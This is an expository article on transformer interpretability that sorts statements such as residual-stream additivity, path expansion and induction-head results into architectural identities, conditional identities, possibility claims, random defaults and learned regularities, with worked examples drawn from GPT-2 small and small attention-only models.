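# Which interpretability principles are architectural identities and which are empirical claims

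## What separates an architectural identity from an empirical claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most of it concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The field is an unusual empirical science because researchers can inspect every weight of an open model and rerun any computation exactly, yet still do not know how the model works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes it as the study of formal systems by the empirical methods of observation, conjecture and refutation.

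Interpretability papers contain both architectural identities and empirical claims. An architectural identity follows from the network's equations, so it holds even when the weights are random. Empirical claims depend on what the network learned in training. Papers often use the same vocabulary for both, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of the equations.

### The parts of a transformer

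A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The numbers below are for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study because it is small and open. An embedding matrix supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps for each token.

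Twelve layers then change that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately.

The attention block consists of 12 heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. The dot product of a token's query with the key of an earlier token, or with its own, gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern $A$. The head averages the values according to the pattern and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which brings it back to 768 numbers. At token $i$ the head contributes

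$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions an attention head attends to, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what information the head moves from those positions.

An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The 3,072 intermediate values are its neurons. A normalisation step precedes each block. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that some later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the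 subtraction. After the last layer, one more normalisation and the unembedding matrix convert the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers speak of heads and MLPs "reading from" and "writing to" the residual stream. The words stand for a matrix multiplication and an addition. Whatever a block computes, the network adds the result to the vector it already has:

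$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{layer}(x).$$

Each layer of GPT-2 small adds its outputs to the running vector, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding, the position vector, 144 attention head outputs, 12 MLP outputs, and some constant bias terms. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies one circuit in the model, describes the whole forward pass as a loop of such additions.

Much of the field's way of describing these parts comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They presented the description as a "new but mathematically equivalent way" of conceptualising transformers, which means it is another way of writing the same computation and not a finding. They wrote that "we don't intend to claim that any of these points are necessarily novel" about their conceptual points, and they credited earlier work with deriving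 the same structure of paths through the network. They saw their contribution as using the mathematics for interpretability.

But the paper also reports discoveries. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, which raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. This count could not have been derived by algebra alone. Elhage and colleagues based it on the eigenvalues of each head's full OV circuit. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix should have as many negative as positive.

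### Five kinds of statement

An *architectural identity* is a statement that follows from the network's equations for every setting of the weights and every input. The sum of outputs above is an example.

A *conditional identity* is also exact, but only under a stated simplification or assumption. For example, LayerNorm is not linear, because it divides a vector by a standard deviation that depends on that vector. If we treat the standard deviation as fixed, LayerNorm becomes a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and we can merge both into the weights of the next block.

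A *possibility claim* is a claim only that some setting of the weights would make the model do a given thing. A single construction proves it, but doesn't show whether training ever produces such weights.

A *random default* is a property that random weights, or random vectors in high dimensions, have with high probability without any training. For instance, two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of 0.036 (Wang, 2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*).

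A *learned regularity* is a property that trained models have but other weights in the same architecture lack. Only evidence can establish it, and that evidence must include a comparison with a null model, which lacks the claimed structure. The null model is usually the same network with random weights.

These labels apply to statements, not topics. "Heads use separate subspaces" could fall under any of the last three labels, depending on whether the speaker means that heads can use separate subspaces, that random heads nearly do, or that trained heads do so more than chance would explain.

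### Telling them apart

Four questions do most of the sorting.

| Status | True for all weights? | True at random initialisation? | Survives a change of architecture? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural identity | Yes | Yes | Only if the equations behind it do | An error in the derivation |
| Conditional identity | Yes, given the assumption | Yes, given the assumption | Only if the equations behind it do | An error in the derivation (a false assumption makes it inapplicable) |
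| Possibility claim | Need not be; one setting is enough | Perhaps | Depends on the room the new design leaves | A proof that no weights do it |
| Random default | No | Almost always | Usually, if the dimensions stay high | Random networks without it |
| Learned regularity | No | No | Open until someone measures | Trained models without it, or random networks with it |

The first question calls for a proof, since nobody can try every setting of the weights. A single counterexample settles it the other way.

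One way to test whether a statement is an architectural identity is to initialise the network, skip the training, and measure. If the statement fails, it isn't an identity. If it holds, it might be an identity or might only be typical of random weights, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. For example, a thousand random pairs of directions in 768 dimensions will almost certainly all have cosines between -0.2 and 0.2, because by Wang's figures the chance of any one pair falling outside that range is about 2 in 100 million. That limit on cosines isn't an identity, because two directions can be equal, and training can make them so. A result from random networks therefore needs a derivation before it counts as an identity. Showing that a trained network learned a result also requires checking whether random networks have it.

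Changing the architecture gives answers that may surprise. One might expect identities to be the sturdiest statements in the field, but an identity is only as durable as the design it describes. In the DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, replaced the plain update with

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $X_l$ holds several parallel streams, $F_l$ is the layer, and $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ are mixing weights that the network computes from its input. The plain update is the special case with one stream and all three weights equal to 1. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for Attention Residuals, a design by the Kimi Team in which each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights set by a softmax. The equal-weight sum no longer holds in that design, but a weaker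 identity does, since each layer's input is still some weighted sum of earlier outputs.

Induction heads, by contrast, are learned, yet they appear in several architectures, so the fact that a statement holds across architectures is poor evidence that it is an identity. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described them in two-layer models without MLPs. Wang works with them in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, which encode position differently and run attention and MLP in parallel rather than in sequence.

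An architectural identity differs from an empirical claim in that no observation could refute it. If the recorded outputs don't add up to the recorded stream, within rounding error, the code has a bug. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, and by that standard an identity is a tool for explaining networks rather than an explanation of any of them. Claims that something is possible are almost impossible to refute by experiment, since searching a hundred trained models without finding an example would not disprove them.

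A correction to the 2021 paper shows the difference. Elhage and colleagues had measured how strongly the second-layer heads of a small model draw on its first-layer heads, and concluded that only one first-layer head mattered. They later found that their software had computed a matrix norm with a shortcut that is valid only for traces and eigenvalues. The corrected diagram showed two induction heads also drawing on another first-layer head. The correction changed that empirical claim but did not affect path expansion, which multiplies out the layers into separate routes.

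### Two heads in GPT-2 small

We can make all five kinds of statement about one pair of heads, L4H7 and L8H10, where the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) finds that L4H7 attends mostly to the token's own position. L8H10 belongs to a known circuit for picking the right name in a sentence that names two people.

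*The outputs of heads L4H7 and L8H10 add.* This is an architectural identity, because both outputs are separate terms in the final residual stream whatever the weights. It does not make the heads independent, since L8H10 computes its output from a stream that already contains L4H7's output.

*With attention held fixed, their joint effect multiplies out exactly.* Run the model on a sentence, record both attention patterns and the normalisation scales, and freeze them. L8H10 is now a linear function of the stream. Stack the token vectors entering L4H7 as the columns of a matrix $X$. Leaving out the frozen scales, the part of L8H10's output that comes directly from L4H7 is

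$$W_{OV}^{(8)}\, W_{OV}^{(4)}\, X\, \left(A^{(8)} A^{(4)}\right)^\top.$$

The formula looks like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. It is a conditional identity because it treats L8H10's attention pattern as fixed. In the running model, a change in L4H7's output can also change that pattern by shifting L8H10's queries and keys.

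Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes to a subspace of at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its query, key and value matrices each read from a subspace of at most 64. Elhage and colleagues conclude that heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces" and not interact. This is plainly possible for two heads, but not for all 144 heads in the model if each uses its full width, because 768 dimensions have room for only 12 mutually perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions.

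*Random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap little.* Yamagiwa and colleagues measure overlap on a scale from 0, for perpendicular subspaces, to 64, for identical ones. Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 by their formula. An overlap of about 5 is therefore a random default, and anyone who reported on that basis that two trained heads "use mostly separate subspaces" would be describing something the pair had before training.

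The statement *this pair avoids overlap* is about what training did, so only the trained weights can settle it. It is false for L4H7 and L8H10. Wang scores how closely the directions one head writes align with those a later head reads, compared with random orientations of the same matrices. This pair scores 15.7 standard deviations above chance, whereas a perfectly perpendicular pair would score 36 below. Other pairs do avoid overlap. In GPT-2 small, 34, 27 or 65 per cent of pairs score at least two standard deviations below chance, depending on whether the later head takes the signal in through its keys, queries or values, against 2 per cent in a randomly initialised copy. These scores come from the weights alone, so they show which heads could affect each other, but not how much passes between them on any particular text.

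## Which statements about transformers hold whatever the weights?

Four statements hold for every setting of a standard transformer's weights. Layer outputs add together, head outputs add together, a head depends on its four matrices only through two products, and no information travels from later tokens to earlier ones. A fifth, path expansion, is exact for attention-only models once we fix the attention patterns. Each derivation relies on some feature of the design.

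### Layers and heads add up

Write $x_0$ for a token's embedding plus its position vector, and $F_l$ for whatever the $l$-th block computes, including its normalisation step. Substituting each update into the next gives

$$x_1 = x_0 + F_1(x_0), \qquad x_2 = x_1 + F_2(x_1) = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1),$$

and after $L$ blocks

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} F_l(x_{l-1}).$$

The derivation assumes nothing about $F_l$, so it covers MLPs as well as attention. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) that the number of terms in this sum grows only linearly with depth.

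The derivation assumes that the network adds the new vector to the old one without otherwise changing it. GPT-2 meets this condition because it normalises only the copy that a block reads. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, so its final vector is not a plain sum of block outputs. Elhage and colleagues note that ResNets, the image networks that made residual connections popular, can also apply nonlinear functions to the stream.

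A block's output always remains a term in the sum, but a later block can cancel it by writing its negative, so the information it carried may be lost. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this. The identity allows such cancellation but doesn't imply that it happens.

Heads within a layer add up for a similar reason. The usual description of an attention layer stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. In GPT-2 small, 12 results of 64 numbers make a vector of 768. Cut the output matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one per head, and the rules of matrix multiplication give

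$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h\, r^h.$$

Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 2 and 5, and the output matrix has columns $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 1)$. Multiplying the matrix by the stacked vector $(2, 5)$ gives $(2, 11)$. Multiplying each head's number by its own column and adding the results gives $(2, 6) + (0, 5)$, which is the same. The stacked form runs faster on hardware because it uses one big multiplication instead of twelve small ones, but the sum is easier to reason about.

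### A head depends on two products

A head has four weight matrices, but its behaviour depends only on $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. For the second product, take the head's output at token $i$ and move the output matrix inside the sum:

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

$W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the head's output only through their product, $W_O W_V$. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ by $M W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ multiplies every value vector by $M$ but leaves the head's output unchanged. Similarly, replacing $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves $W_Q^\top W_K$, and therefore the attention scores, unchanged.

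In GPT-2 small, both products have rank at most 64, the head dimension, because each reduces its input to 64 numbers. $W_O W_V$ is a 768-by-768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its two factors contain only 98,304 numbers, of which 4,096 are redundant, one for each entry in $M$. Because of the rank limit, a head's OV circuit reads from and writes to subspaces of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional stream, however the model is trained.

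Bias terms and rotary position encoding complicate the statement for real models. GPT-2 adds biases to its queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues treat these as ordinary weights by giving the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle set by the token's position. The score then involves $W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K$, where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. Each distance has its own product, still of rank at most 64, so the single matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ no longer determines the scores.

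Once the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ is fixed, the contribution from $j$ depends only on $x_j$ and the OV circuit. This limits what a single head can express, as we show below with one-layer models.

### Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones

In language models with a causal mask, such as GPT-2, the stream vector at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The mask sets $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever token $j$ comes after token $i$. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so the property holds. Each layer preserves it, because attention adds a mixture of vectors from positions 1 to $i$, and the MLP and the normalisation work on each position separately. By induction, the property holds after every layer. Models such as BERT, which attend in both directions, lack it.

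Because of the causal mask, appending text to a prompt leaves all earlier vectors unchanged, so software can store the keys and values of a long prompt and reuse them. At the first position, the mask leaves each head only one token to attend to, so the attention weight is 1 whatever the QK circuit contains. Observing this weight is therefore not evidence about what a head has learned.

The mask can also let a model without position vectors work out a token's position. If every text opens with the same special token, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives that token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, and later layers could recover the position from that weight. Whether a trained model does so is an empirical question.

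### Path expansion

Additivity treats each block's output as a single term. Path expansion splits that output further, according to where the block's input came from. The split works only if the block is linear, meaning that applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding. An attention layer is linear under these conditions:

- The model has no MLPs, because their neurons apply a nonlinear function.
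- We leave out normalisation, or fix its scale at the recorded value.
- We fix every attention pattern at the values recorded on one text.

Let $H_l$ be the linear map that layer $l$ then applies to the whole stack of token vectors, summed over its heads. Each layer turns $X$ into $(I + H_l)X$, where $I$ stands for leaving the stream as it is. For two layers,

$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1) = I + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1.$$

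Each term is a route through the network. For a worked case, take a single token with a two-number stream and let

$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $(1, 1)$, layer 1 adds twice the first coordinate to the second, which gives $(1, 3)$. Layer 2 then adds three times the second coordinate to the first, which gives $(10, 3)$. The expansion gives the same vector as a sum over four paths.

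| Path | Matrix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Skips both layers | $I$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Layer 1 only | $H_1$ | $(0, 2)$ |
| Layer 2 only | $H_2$ | $(3, 0)$ |
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | $H_2 H_1$ | $(6, 0)$ |
| Sum | | $(10, 3)$ |

Additivity alone gives layer 2's output as a single term, $(9, 0)$. The expansion splits the 9 into 3 that came directly from the embedding and 6 that passed through layer 1.

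Every extra layer doubles the number of paths, since a path can enter the layer or skip it, so $n$ layers give $2^n$ paths. If we count each head separately, a path can enter any one of $H$ heads or skip the layer, which gives $(1 + H)^n$ paths. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 paths: one direct, 24 through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gives the number of paths through exactly $l$ heads as $\binom{n}{l} H^l$. An attention-only model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads would have about 23 trillion paths, and 77 per cent of them would pass through a head in at least 11 of the 12 layers.

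Dong and colleagues published this structure nine months before Elhage and colleagues and did not freeze the attention patterns. In their theorem, each path has a fixed weight matrix and a token-mixing matrix that depends on the input. The sum is exact for a given text because we can insert the patterns the model computed for it. Freezing the patterns becomes an assumption only when we intervene, because deleting an early head also changes later attention patterns.

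We can expand the attention scores in the same way. Before the softmax, a second-layer head's score is a product of a query side and a key side, and each side is the embedding plus the outputs of 12 first-layer heads. Multiplying out gives 13 times 13, or 169, terms. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when a first-layer head's output enters through the query, and K-composition when it enters through the key. V-composition, in which the output enters through the value, produces the virtual attention heads counted above as pairs. The expansion of the scores stops at the softmax because the softmax is not linear.

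### What small models must do and what they learn

A zero-layer transformer has only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$. If it adds no position vector, its logits are $W_U W_E t$, where $t$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the current token and 0 elsewhere. Whether the weights are trained or random, the prediction can depend only on the current token, so the model can express at most bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another.

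The architecture does not guarantee that those statistics are correct. With random weights, $W_U W_E$ is a table of meaningless scores. Training moves it towards the true bigram log-likelihoods because those minimise the loss, but it may not reach them, since a table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries and a stream of width 768 limits its rank to 768.

The same architecture can also make very different predictions at different stages of training. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that have to estimate token statistics from their input sequence. The model's predictions start out uniform, then follow the frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs, with long plateaus along the way. The paper traces the plateaus to points where the loss is flat and the model's predictions match the simpler statistics. Every identity in this section holds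 at every stage, so none could explain which stage a model has reached.

Adding one attention layer without an MLP gives, at position $i$ and with normalisation ignored,

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j.$$

The first term is the bigram table again. In each of the other terms, the current token attends to an earlier token, which raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. Elhage and colleagues call each triple of earlier, current and next token a skip-trigram, and describe the one-layer model as an ensemble of one bigram model and several skip-trigram models. This description fits any weights, but the softmax normalizes attention across all visible tokens, so the strength of a skip-trigram also depends on what else is in the text.

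Training determines which skip-trigrams a model contains. In the trained models, Elhage and colleagues found one in which an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes" as the next token, as in "Knesset". A one-layer model with random weights has skip-trigram tables of the same form and size, but their entries are noise.

Elhage and colleagues observe that a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises both "mind" and "bay", because what the head moves does not depend on which token is attending. Any single head has this limitation, though the bigram term or another head can offset the error. How often such errors occur in trained models is an empirical question, and Elhage and colleagues report finding them often.

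### One layer and two layers on the induction task

Induction heads perform the induction task, which is to predict B after "A B … A". A two-layer model can solve it with a previous-token head in the first layer, which writes into each position some information about the token before it. A second-layer head uses that information in its keys. When the current token is A, the head's query matches the key at B's position, because that key contains the information that A came before. The head then copies B. This is called K-composition, and it needs two layers because the key at each position in a one-layer model comes from that position's own token and contains no information about the token before it.

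That argument rules out one mechanism but leaves open whether a single layer could solve the task another way. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that if any one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task on all sequences of length $n$, then $hmp$ must be at least a constant times $n$. This holds even for an alphabet of three symbols. The proof allows arbitrary functions for the queries, keys, values and output at each position, so adding an MLP after the attention layer does not remove the limit.

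The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds a position $i^*$, and Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so the message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now interleave their data into one sequence,

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \ldots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

where the $f$ symbols are Alice's bits, and Bob's $e$ symbols are all 0 except for a question mark at $i^*$. The sequence ends in a question mark, so the correct induction answer is the symbol after the earlier question mark, which is Alice's bit number $i^*$.

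Bob can therefore use a transformer that solves the task to find the answer. To compute a head's output at the last position, he needs only the attention-weighted average value of Alice's tokens, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of their total unnormalised attention weight. For $h$ heads at about $p$ bits per number, Alice's message is $C hmp$ bits long for some constant $C$. The message must be at least $k$ bits long, so $hmp$ is at least $k/C$, or $(n-1)/(2C)$.

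Two-layer models can be far smaller. Sanford and colleagues cite constructions with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without MLPs. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match the last several tokens instead of one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives constructions for both induction heads and recognising correctly nested brackets, a task on which single-layer models face a similar size limit. All these constructions are possibility claims, since they show that suitable weights exist.

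The one-layer theorem applies only when the text is very long compared with the model. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained typically had 12 heads, a width of 768 and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is 147,456, or 12,288 if we count only the 64 numbers in each head's value vector. For 2,048 tokens, the proof requires a product of at most about 1,000, so it does not rule out a one-layer model of that size solving the task. The theorem also concerns a perfect score on every possible sequence, whereas a language model can lower its loss by being right most of the time.

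For models of ordinary size, the evidence that induction needs two attention layers comes largely from training results. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues (2023) had trouble training one-layer models on an induction task that two-layer models could learn.

There is good evidence that trained two-layer models contain induction heads. Elhage and colleagues fed their model random tokens repeated three times, a sequence with none of the usual statistics of language, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier match. The weights also fit the proposed mechanism, since the relevant QK terms had mostly positive eigenvalues, which are required for matching a token with itself. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) later tested and refined hypotheses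 about induction heads in an attention-only model by intervening on chosen paths to find which ones matter for the behaviour.

### How much each path matters

Path expansion lists the paths through a network but doesn't show how much each one contributes. In the worked example, the path through both layers contributed 6 and the path through layer 2 alone contributed 3. Multiplying both matrices by 0.1 changes those contributions to 0.06 and 0.3. The algebra and the number of paths stay the same, so only measurement can show which paths matter in a trained model.

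Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each order lower the loss, where a path's order is the number of heads on it. No stored activation corresponds to "all paths through two heads", so they ran the model several times with frozen attention patterns. In the first of these runs, they saved every head's output but did not add it to the residual stream. In each later run, they added the outputs saved from the previous run in place of the new ones, and saved the new ones for the next run. Each later run includes paths one head longer than the run before.

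In the worked example, the first of these runs includes only the direct path and ends at $(1, 1)$. The next adds the single-layer paths and ends at $(4, 3)$, and the last ends at the full output, $(10, 3)$. In a real model, the change in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the order of paths just added.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the 144 paths through pairs of heads, called virtual heads, together had only a small effect. Among paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads mattered more than those through first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

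The heads can still depend on one another despite this result, because all the runs use attention patterns from the intact model. An induction head's pattern depends on the previous-token head in the layer below, and deleting that head would disable the induction head, but the measurement still counts the induction head as a single-head path. The result rules out a large role for V-composition in that model but provides no evidence against Q- or K-composition.

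Dong and colleagues trained three small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points. They then computed predictions using only random samples of paths of one length. Predictions from paths through a single head had accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while those from long paths were little better than guessing. They concluded that the models rely almost entirely on short paths. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because a long path that is useless alone could still correct the output of other paths.

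Long paths are also likely to be weak for a structural reason. Each attention pattern replaces a token's vector with a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. Dong and colleagues proved that without skip connections or MLPs, and with small enough weights, all token vectors converge to the same vector extremely fast as depth grows. When they removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, they saw this collapse both before and after training. Some of the advantage of short paths may therefore come from the architecture rather than from what the models learned.

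In the best-known measurement of path length, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*) studied an image network with 54 residual modules, which has $2^{54}$ paths. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95 per cent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. This result comes from counting the paths, so it holds for any weights.

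Because the modules are nonlinear, only the network's gradient, and not its output, is a sum over these paths, as Chen and colleagues note. The chain rule gives the gradient as a product with one factor $I + J_l$ for each module, where $J_l$ is the matrix of the module's derivatives at the current input. This product expands just as the attention-only model does. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length in a trained network and found that the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. After they multiplied by the number of paths of each length, almost all the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 modules long, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

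To check this, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deleting a single module from a trained network also usually did little harm, although it removes half of all paths. Deletion mostly removes long paths. With 10 modules gone, about 0.1 per cent of all paths remain, but about 10 per cent of 10-module paths do.

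These experiments show that a few short paths carried most of the training signal in that network. Veit and colleagues measured gradients only in a trained network, so their results do not show whether training produced the decay or whether random weights would also give it.

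## Does an additive residual stream make a transformer linear?

The residual stream is a sum, but a transformer is not a linear function of its input or of the stream at an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the stream has a "deeply linear structure" because each layer reads from it with a matrix multiplication and writes to it by addition. Other researchers have used this linearity to justify adding vectors to the stream or decoding a middle layer as if it were the last. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be a linear function of.

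### Adding a vector at one layer

Hewitt shows that the residual stream is linear in the block outputs, because their sum can be written as a matrix with those outputs as columns, multiplied by a vector of ones. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ at an early layer, however, every later block receives the altered stream and computes a different output, so the columns of the matrix change too. The stream at later layers therefore need not shift by $v$, or even by a simple function of $v$. Hewitt attributes this to the nonlinear function in the MLPs, the normalisation, and attention, which brings in vectors from other tokens. He thinks the first two matter most.

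A stream of one number is enough to show the problem. Let a single block compute $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The final value is $x + F(x)$. The stream starts at 1, and we add different amounts to it before the block.

| Amount added | Stream entering the block | Block output | Final value | Change in final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
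| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

In every row, the final value is the sum of the stream and the block output, so the residual stream is additive. But doubling the edit from 1 to 2 triples its effect. The effect also depends on the stream's starting value, so the edit alone doesn't determine it. Adding 1 to a stream of 3 raises the final value by 2 instead of 1.

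Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense. Each block replaces the vector instead of adding to it, so the current vector is a weighted sum of all block outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If such a sum made transformers deeply linear, it would make every neural network deeply linear.

He accepts that the last step of a transformer is log-linear. The logits are a matrix times the normalised final vector, so the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is a linear function of that vector. The logits can therefore vary in no more dimensions than the residual stream has, and researchers have used this limit to work out the width of proprietary models.

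Hewitt also accepts that additive edits often work. Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to push a model towards some behaviour, can approximate changes to high-level concepts. He suggests residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to such edits, but he wants researchers to judge each method by its results, not by the architecture. Small edits also have a more general explanation, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, with or without residual connections. How large that range is in a trained model is an empirical question.

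### Virtual weights

The best reply to Hewitt is that blocks read from and write to the stream through fixed matrices, even though the computation between reading and writing is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in an early MLP writes $(1, 2)$ to the stream for each unit of activation, and a neuron in a later MLP reads the stream with weights $(3, -1)$. Their virtual weight is $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 1$. With normalisation left out, raising the early neuron's activation by 5 directly adds 5 to the later neuron's input, whatever else is in the stream and however many blocks lie between them. The later neuron's output still depends on its nonlinear function, and the blocks in between may also respond to the change.

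A network without residual connections has no such direct connection between distant blocks, because the earlier block's output has a weight of 0. Hewitt's comparison is correct about linearity but omits this difference.

Hewitt also objects that starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear, and that fixed input weights don't exclude any part of the stream if they span all of it, as an MLP's can. An attention head's input weights do exclude part of the stream. In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value matrices together read at most 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the other 576 or more can affect the head only through the normalisation scale.

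Whether virtual weights predict what happens in a running model is an empirical question. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues altered the signal in these neurons and measured the response of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. They also computed, from the weights alone, how well each later direction's input weights aligned with what the first neurons write. Within each model, this alignment correlated with the strength of the response (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82), but it did not predict the sign of the response and covered only the direct connection.

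"Linear" therefore fairly describes the connections between blocks but not the whole network. Elhage and colleagues said they could linearise through attention layers but not through MLPs, because of the activation function.

### What normalisation leaves behind

The fixed parts of LayerNorm merge into the weights of the next block, as noted earlier, and the algebra shows what remains. Write $C$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned scale and shift, and $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation of the vector's entries. If the next block starts by multiplying by $W$, it computes

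$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\big)\,x + W\beta.$$

The matrix in brackets and the vector $W\beta$ are the same for every input, so they can replace the block's original weights and bias without changing any output.

No fixed matrix can absorb the remaining factor, $1/\sigma(x)$. Doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma(x)$, so LayerNorm returns practically the same vector, whereas a linear function would return one twice as long. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalisation instead, because it uses a fixed mean and variance once training ends and so folds into the weights completely.

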